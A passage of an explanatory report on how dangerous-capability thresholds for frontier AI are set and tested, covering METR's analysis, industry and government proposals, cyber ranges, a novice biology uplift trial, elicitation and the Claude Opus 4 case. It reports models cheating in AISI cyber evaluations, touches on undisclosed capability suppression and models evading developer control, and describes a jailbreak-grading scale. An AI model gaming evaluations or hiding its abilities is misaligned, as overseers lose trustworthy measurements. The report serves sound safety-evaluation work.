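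On research speed, METR argued that to work ten times as fast, an engineer can spend at most a tenth of the original time on whatever the AI leaves to people. In at least some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes longer than that. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need nearly complete automation with very little oversight, and METR did not expect systems to be reliable enough for this. It expected a model's time horizon at 80% success to be roughly four times shorter than at 50%, so a model with a 20-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only about 5 hours at 80%.

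Rogue replication would require a system to run complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR also thought that benchmarks overstate AI agents' abilities. Agents that could complete many one-hour coding tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later systems.

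This approach has the advantage that anyone can challenge a particular step. For instance, METR assumed that people would keep reviewing code in detail. A company that mostly stopped doing so could reach a tenfold speed-up with a less capable model than METR had in mind, and would be less likely to notice if something went wrong. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for AI research contain nothing as easy to challenge. Their numbers aren't directly comparable with METR's, however, because the companies measure the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power, while METR measures the speed of researchers.

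However, METR can't require a developer to act when a model reaches one of its levels. Its report also did not cover weapons or other misuse, and its conclusion extended only to April 2026 and assumed no sudden breakthrough. It is also unclear whether its tasks can still measure time horizons this long.

Academics have also proposed thresholds, some of which cover a wider range of harms. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommended thresholds for "intolerable" risk in categories including weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy, but also deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. It advised policymakers and companies to aim for good thresholds instead of waiting for perfect ones, because data are scarce and the technology moves fast. Deciding which harms to include is a value judgement that someone has to make before anyone can debate how much of each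 harm is tolerable. For example, a model that discriminated against millions of job applicants might fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires deaths, grave injuries or enormous economic damage.

### Common levels from an industry body

If every company used the same levels, a cautious company would be less likely to lose business to a lenient one, and customers could compare models. The companies have taken a small step towards common levels through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the forum's draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Jailbreaks are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

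The scale scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The four scores together give a rating from low to critical. The scale rates weaknesses in a model's safeguards rather than the model's capability, so it isn't yet a common capability threshold. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

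The draft also measures capability gain against a baseline that changes over time, which would matter more if companies used the same method for capability thresholds. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools and models already provide, so one rated serious in 2026 might score zero in 2028. The Forum's members would raise that baseline through their own releases.

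More generally, when an industry body sets the levels, the companies bound by them have to agree to them, and a member is unlikely to support a level that would stop its next product. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a body with a somewhat different role. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, companies from any country would submit open and closed models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and the body would update its evaluations every quarter. Quarterly updates would help with outdated tests, but the body would still need an answer to how much risk is too much.

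### Governments set the rules, and sometimes the levels

The European Union takes a middle course. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define risk tiers and criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk. Developers still choose the levels, but they must write them down and cover the risks the Code addresses. This may already have changed which risks companies define tiers for. OpenAI leaves persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, but the governance framework it wrote to meet its legal obligations has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

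A company can adopt the structure of the Code without adopting strict levels. METR (2025) released a template for company frameworks, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, with a section for risk tiers. METR said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. In Britain, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the rules, starting with the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks".

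In the United States, Anthropic has proposed numerical thresholds in a draft bill it showed to members of Congress, as Politico reported in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a company from releasing or using a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge to halt the model.

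These figures describe only the size of the harm, and by that measure they are stricter than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The test accounts for probability only through the words "foreseeable" and "imminent", which could make it very lenient. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one percentage point. That would add 100 expected deaths a year, ten times the number allowed in the invented example. A judge could still reasonably doubt that a one-in-100 chance over a year was an imminent risk.

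The reported grounds for blocking a model are also narrower than Anthropic's own concerns, because they omit automated AI research. The company's policy has a threshold for such research, and the June 2026 proposals behind the bill included it among four categories of catastrophic risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

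Critics accused Anthropic of letting technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts", as Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) puts it. This seems partly unfair, because any rule short of a ban accepts some expected deaths, and leaving out the number just makes it harder to see how many. The complaint about who wrote the number is stronger, since Anthropic would have to obey the law. But Congress could change the number before voting on it, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can change the company's own policy. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft borrows language from California's AI laws and would override some state laws.

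Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026. Under that bill, the largest developers would each hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards and governance achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). What counts as "acceptable" is a value judgement. If the government doesn't define it, the verifiers will have to, and developers would have a reason to choose a verifier with a lenient definition.

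Other American proposals give the decision to a public body:

- Senator Maria Cantwell wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.
- Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency review each covered model before release. Deployment would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.
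- Experts advising California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned proposal, contains the most complete plan for government-set hazard levels for AI models. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

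The models for thresholds set by an outside body are the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories. They appeal because a laboratory can't declare its pathogen harmless to meet a deadline, and all laboratories use the same scale, so an inspector knows what to look for.

But the comparison holds only partly. A known pathogen has much the same properties in every laboratory, so officials can put it on a list. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier AI system can do depends on its context, its prompts and the tools connected to it. An unchanged model could move up the hazard scale when somebody gives it better software. Six months is also a short time to make a technical estimate that well-informed people have failed to make. Anthropic has had to keep revising its threshold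 for AI research, even though it was writing about its own work. The agencies could probably agree sooner on how much risk to tolerate than on which capabilities produce it.

A threshold set by a government doesn't automatically have public consent either. The White House discussed a framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Secrecy may keep useful information from attackers, but it also prevents citizens from knowing what risk their government has accepted for them, much as a vague threshold prevents them from knowing what risk a company has accepted.

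### Conflict of interest against knowledge of the model

People who want outsiders to set the thresholds mostly argue that developers have a conflict of interest. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argues that technology companies have repeatedly shown they can't be trusted to write their own safety rules. A developer earns the revenue from a release but bears only part of the harm if the model helps someone kill thousands of people. This can matter even when the developer acts in good faith, because the plausible limits on uplift cover so wide a range that a company in a hurry can reach a convenient answer using assumptions that all look reasonable.

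In partial reply, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that responsible practices attract talented recruits, which pushes competitors to copy them. This could keep a company from loosening its thresholds if recruits and customers could tell whose were stricter. Brundage and co-authors (2026) argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, so at the moment recruits and customers mostly can't tell.

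Developers' best argument for setting thresholds themselves is that they know the model, and METR's work supports it. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on OpenAI's statements that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve its performance drastically, and that METR's 20-hour assumption was reasonable in light of confidential information. METR did not verify these statements. Without them, an outsider might have set its threshold in the wrong place.

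A developer's knowledge of its model covers less of the problem than it seems to, though. In the weapons calculation, the developer knows most about how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success, but an intelligence agency is more likely to know how many groups try and how often they fail without AI. Gottheimer similarly says that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace government reviews. Knowing more about a model also doesn't settle how many deaths are acceptable. And a developer can share much of what it knows with outsiders who don't have its interest in selling the product, as OpenAI did with METR.

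Developers' knowledge therefore gives them a strong claim to take part in the technical estimate, but almost none to set the acceptable risk alone. Governments have a better claim to set it, although they have interests of their own. According to the Associated Press, President Trump sees the AI industry as driving the stock market, and a Semafor columnist suggests that early access to new models could help the government with offensive cyber operations. Publishing the accepted level of risk would make it easier to notice when such interests had influenced it.

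This division of work would also suit the different speeds of legislation and AI development. A legislature could fix the acceptable risk, which shouldn't need to change with each new model, and leave the capability thresholds to people who can revise them every few months. But converting the acceptable risk into capability thresholds depends on assumptions that could be wrong. Suppose the law allowed 10 added expected deaths a year, and a developer assumed 2 such deaths without the model when the true figure was 20. The developer would set its limit at an uplift of 6 times instead of 1.5, while appearing to comply. The legislature would therefore have to give someone other than the developer the power to reject those assumptions.

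## Designing and running the evaluations

Regardless of who sets a capability threshold, an evaluation team has to turn it into tests. A threshold such as "meaningful assistance to novices" cannot be tested directly, so the team picks measurable tasks that have some bearing on it. The quickest tests are only loosely related to the threshold. The most informative ones take months, and the company may be selling a newer model by the time they finish.

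### From a threshold to a set of tests

The team starts by listing the steps in the threat model. For the hypothetical weapons group, it would focus mostly on production, the step where the group is most likely to fail, and would split that step into knowing the procedure, troubleshooting and manual skill. Written questions can test knowledge and troubleshooting, but the team can only find out how much manual skill matters by having people work in a laboratory.

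OpenAI roughly follows this method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes practical laboratory skill as one of the main obstacles for a novice, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down). OpenAI therefore uses four question sets about those skills for its High threshold. It sees inventing and designing new pathogens as the obstacles at its Critical threshold, so it has separate tests of biological design for that level.

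Each test also needs a score that triggers action, and the team should fix it before seeing any results. OpenAI takes its trigger scores from human experts. It gives these figures for three of the four sets:

| Question set | Questions | Trigger score | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
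| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra passed the trigger on three of the four sets, including the fourth, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

The threshold concerns how much the model helps novices, but these triggers compare the model with experts, presumably because a novice with such a model has an expert to consult. But a novice may not know what to ask, and may need much less than expert help to get past a particular obstacle. A score of 31% doesn't correspond to any particular uplift, so a company that had accepted the invented limit of 1.5 times couldn't work out a pass mark from that limit.

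The team should also decide beforehand what to do when the tests disagree. Suppose each of four tests has a 10% chance of a false alarm on a harmless model. If one warning is enough to trigger action, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%. Now suppose each test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time. If the team acts only when all four give a warning, it misses about 34% of dangerous models. (Both figures assume that the tests err independently. Tests of similar skills probably err together, which makes both problems milder but also makes four tests worth less than they seem.)

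### Question sets

Most testing begins with question sets because they are cheap to run. Software can grade most of the answers, so a team can repeat the tests on every new version of a model. A low score is fairly informative if the team has tried hard to get the model's best performance. For example, a model that can't explain in a written test why an experiment failed is unlikely to help a novice fix one.

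High scores are harder to interpret, partly because the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI keeps its tacit-knowledge questions unpublished for this reason. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer method, in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. The model could not have memorised those results, but 21 is a small sample.

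The format of the questions also affects the score, since a model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25% of them right. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into short-answer ones, which are harder and closer to what a user would ask. But even a perfect score on realistic questions shows only that the model has the knowledge.

### Automated tasks and expert red-teaming

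In an automated agent task, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, and a program checks whether it reached the goal. In cybersecurity, the task is usually a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a weakness in a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The hardest level is meant for people with at least ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model completed a task at that level before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

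These tasks show that a model can do something, not just describe it. But each one tests a single skill, and real attacks require many skills in sequence.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, can find dangers that the designers of automated tests didn't anticipate. A virologist can follow up a vague answer, or notice a subtle error or a suggestion that no test question covers. OpenAI considered expert assessments alongside its test results in August 2026, when it decided that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

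The weakness of red-teaming is that the results depend on who does it and for how long. If three specialists find nothing in two days, it is hard to know whether a fourth would have found something, or to compare the result with that of last year's model. Experts can also unintentionally make a model seem more dangerous than it is. They ask good questions and discard bad answers, so some of the expertise in the plan they produce with the model is their own.

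### A simulated attack on a company network

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. AISI built one called The Last Ones, in which an attack on a company takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The range has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, groups the steps into nine milestones so that models get credit for partial progress, which makes the range useful as an early warning.

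AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. The later results in this table come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| Model | Runs that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |

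The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. GLM-5.2, the strongest model with publicly available weights when AISI tested it, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and six successes could be luck. But there is other evidence that the later version was better. It also completed AISI's second range in three of ten runs, and no model had completed that range before.

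The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. It had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, including all 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) notes.

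This is much stronger evidence about well-defended networks, but Zero Energy had no human defenders either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation of the earlier model, found that Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but didn't succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because evaluators have no common definition of "hardened", a word that OpenAI's cyber thresholds also rely on.

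### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, give others only the tools they would have had anyway, and compare their results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

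The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they worked with isn't known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

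Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome as completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce.

Other results looked somewhat better for the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group. Even that gap narrowly missed statistical significance, except among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

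Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have reduced their chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

In the hypothetical weapons example, the maximum acceptable uplift was 1.5 times. The trial's central estimate is just under that, but if the uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 1.5. The laboratory tasks are also only a proxy for the production step, so a company would have to allow for more uncertainty.

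Narrowing the interval would require a far larger trial. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the low success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 9.9%, which is 1.5 times as high.

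The models in the trial did very well on written biology tests, but in the laboratory they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and the wrong materials, errors that an expert might have caught. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show physical technique. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells.

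It is hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates the danger. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one project, as a real group would. On the other hand, they had only four hours' training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

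### Getting the model's best performance

A test can detect a capability only if the model displays it, so getting the model's best performance (elicitation) matters as much as the choice of tasks.

It is better to test a version of the model without safeguards, because otherwise a refusal can look like ignorance. Astra's two scores on OpenAI's 60 tacit-knowledge questions differ by 16 questions, which the model wouldn't fully answer. Counting all 16 as wrong gives 63%, and counting them as correct gives an upper limit of 90%. The trigger lies between the two, so the result depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI gave outside testers a non-refusing version of a later model, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

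Testers also have to supply good tools and enough computing time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the limit, and all six every time without it. On The Last Ones, models were still improving at 100 million tokens. A low limit is fine for tracking a trend, but an attacker has no reason to stay within it, so a safety decision should depend on the result with the larger budget.

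Cost is rarely a good reason to give evaluation runs a small budget. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Time can be a better reason, since the median Zero Energy run took 15.4 hours.

Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on relevant examples, could reveal abilities that prompting misses. It matters most if attackers might get the weights, because they could then fine-tune the model themselves. For instance, they might be able to restore dangerous knowledge that the developer had removed from the training data. AISI found that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was effective but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning.

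Even a thorough team can't try everything that users will invent after release. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound for this reason, and AISI described its results on Zero Energy as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A team can roughly estimate later gains by retesting a year-old model with today's tools and comparing its results with those at launch. It could also plot success against computing time and extend the curve, though the curve may flatten or steepen beyond the tested range.

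It seems sensible to use both elicited tests, which measure what the model could contribute, and trials, which measure what novices currently get from it. Some people object that maximum elicitation is unrealistic when the threat is a novice, and most participants in the laboratory trial certainly didn't get the best out of their models. But one skilled person can package good prompts and tools for thousands of unskilled ones.

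### The safety margin and when to test again

Because tests understate capability and models improve between tests, the score that triggers action should be lower than the level the company considers dangerous. The gap between them is the safety margin.

Early frameworks tied the margin and the testing schedule to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months, and aimed for a sixfold margin. A model that barely passed one test could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, short of the sixfold increase that would make it dangerous. OpenAI's first framework called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.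 In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its maximum interval between tests from three months to six.

This scheme works only if capability depends mostly on training compute. It became less convincing as models began to gain a lot from more computing time while answering and from further training of existing models. AISI published results for two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart, and the later version finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first.

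Developers now tend to organise testing around particular versions and releases. METR found in 2024 that the early frameworks already called for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. A developer tests several versions during development and repeats some of the tests on the one it means to release. This catches improvements that a rule based on compute would miss, but it can leave released models untested. The tools around a model may get much better even if the model doesn't change, so a rule that requires retesting after a set time is still useful.

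The growth rate gives a rough way to connect the schedule to the margin. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Suppose a company thinks the danger begins with tasks that take an expert ten hours:

- If it tests every three months, capability grows about 1.6 times between tests, so the trigger should be no higher than 6.4 hours.
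- If it tests every six months, capability grows about 2.4 times, and the trigger falls to 4.1 hours.
- If it tests every three months but expects users to double the model's reach with better tools, the trigger falls to 3.2 hours.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both outpaced the trend behind these figures, so a careful company would choose an even wider margin. It would then have more false alarms, adding safeguards to models that don't yet need them.

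### Faults in the tests

Tests quickly become saturated, meaning too easy to measure further gains in capability. Every leading model has solved all of AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview also solved AISI's six longest tasks every time, so AISI could no longer tell how long a task the model could handle. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four question sets for the High threshold because they may also be saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model is past an old threshold, but not how far past it is or whether the next model is any more dangerous.

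Other tests contain mistakes. Help Net Security reports that a configuration error in Zero Energy let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the range easier than AISI intended. Models can also cheat, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer in a file that the testers accidentally left accessible, they learn little from its score about the skill they meant to measure. Mistakes can also lower scores, for example when a task is impossible or an answer key is wrong. Someone has to read the transcripts to find these problems.

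The time before a launch is often too short for the better tests. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Three weeks is enough for question sets and some red-teaming. The laboratory trial needed eight weeks for its sessions alone, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before they ended. AISI had trouble even with automated tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It wrote in the system card that limited time reduced the depth of its analysis, and that it couldn't complete its tests of how well people could monitor the model when it acted as an agent.

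Companies could start long trials earlier, on unfinished models, and use the results to judge how well their quick tests predict what people can do. This would make the quick tests more informative, though it wouldn't measure the uplift from the final model.

### What a system card should tell its readers

Outsiders can spot many of these faults only if the developer publishes enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for question sets and similar tests in chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and say that much of the standard would suit other areas too. Its six parts make a good checklist for reading a system card:

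| Part of the report | What it should contain | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The threat model, the results that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | A score means little without a link to some harm |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions, quality checks, and how people or software graded the answers | Bad questions or grading can raise or lower a score |
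| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and the techniques testers used | A low score may come from refusals or lack of effort |
| Model's performance | Typical and best scores, number of runs, uncertainty, and results under other conditions | One run may have been lucky |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how testers got their best effort, or why there were none | "Above human average" could mean above students or above specialists |
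| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and any disagreements | Readers can check whether the company changed its standard after seeing the results |

OpenAI's account of Astra's virology test does well on several of these points, giving the number of questions, the scoring rule, the experts' results and the effect of refusals. Its general description of elicitation is much weaker. OpenAI says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", which is too vague to show how hard it tried.

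It is unusual to ask for forecasts in a safety report, but AISI's experience with the Zero Energy range is a good argument for doing so. AISI had predicted that the range would last through 2026, so everyone could see how badly it had underestimated the pace of progress. Without a prediction, a company can present any result as roughly what it expected.

McCaslin and colleagues found that many reports omit basic information about how the company ran a test or how the results affected its judgement. Some companies also alter a published test without properly explaining the changes, so their scores can't be compared with anyone else's. STREAM addresses only the reporting, so a company could follow it completely and still have run a poor test, though readers would have a chance of noticing.

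Some details, such as sample questions about weapons, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give these details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

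## Judging whether a threshold has been reached

Once a model has been tested, someone has to decide whether the results show that it is above the capability threshold, show that it is below, or leave the question open. If a company can't rule out that its model is above the threshold and therefore treats it as above, it has made a *precautionary determination*.

The wording of a system card often shows which verdict the company reached. "Treating" a model as having reached a threshold usually means that the company couldn't rule the capability out, while saying that the model "meets" the threshold usually means that the company believes it has the capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement, its term for automated AI research.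 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's later determination that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Under OpenAI's written framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and can then find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. The framework doesn't list "can't rule out" as a verdict. The group may find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if the automated tests stayed under their trigger scores, even though OpenAI regards any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

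A verdict that a model is below a threshold is the hardest to support. A company can show that a model is above the threshold with a few convincing demonstrations, such as the model taking over a realistic network. To show that it is below, the company has to establish that nobody could get the model to do the dangerous thing with any prompt, any tools or any affordable amount of computing time, but testers can try only a small sample of these.

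### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 30 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so a model that succeeds almost one time in ten could still fail all 30 attempts by luck. When a model never succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

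| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed all ten attempts to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. By this calculation, its true success rate could have been as high as 26%.

A model with a low success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Someone who uses a model with a 10% success rate 30 times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often retry with little effort and see at once whether an attempt worked. In biology, a failed attempt can use up months and scarce materials, so the chance of success on each attempt matters more.

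Companies can usually afford more runs of automated tests. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range was $168, so 299 runs would cost about $50,000. Experiments with human participants are much harder to scale up.

However, the calculation accounts only for bad luck. Suppose a model never succeeds with the testers' tools but would succeed 40% of the time with better ones. The testers could watch it fail 299 times and learn nothing about how it would perform with the better tools. Similarly, 299 failures to break into one kind of network are little evidence about other kinds. A company that concludes that a model is below the threshold therefore has to argue that its testers tried hard enough and that its tasks resemble the real danger, because extra runs cannot replace that argument.

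### Claude Opus 4: a result close to the limit

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, without having determined that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was much like today's CB-1, which covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's system card, the average score was 25% for the control group, 63% for the group with Opus 4, and 42% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of about 2.5 times for Opus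 4 and 1.7 times for Sonnet 4. Anthropic's threat analysis had found that the risk would stay acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8 times, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4 was under the lower limit, so a company that applied its own numbers mechanically could have declared the model safe. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. This seems right, because the groups were small and the control and Opus 4 averages each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8 times, which is the lower limit.

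The trial was also poorly suited to showing that the model was above the threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times, short of the criterion of 5. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, the trial could not have met it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Every participant made at least one critical error, which is some evidence that the plans would have failed.

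The other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Result that would matter | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
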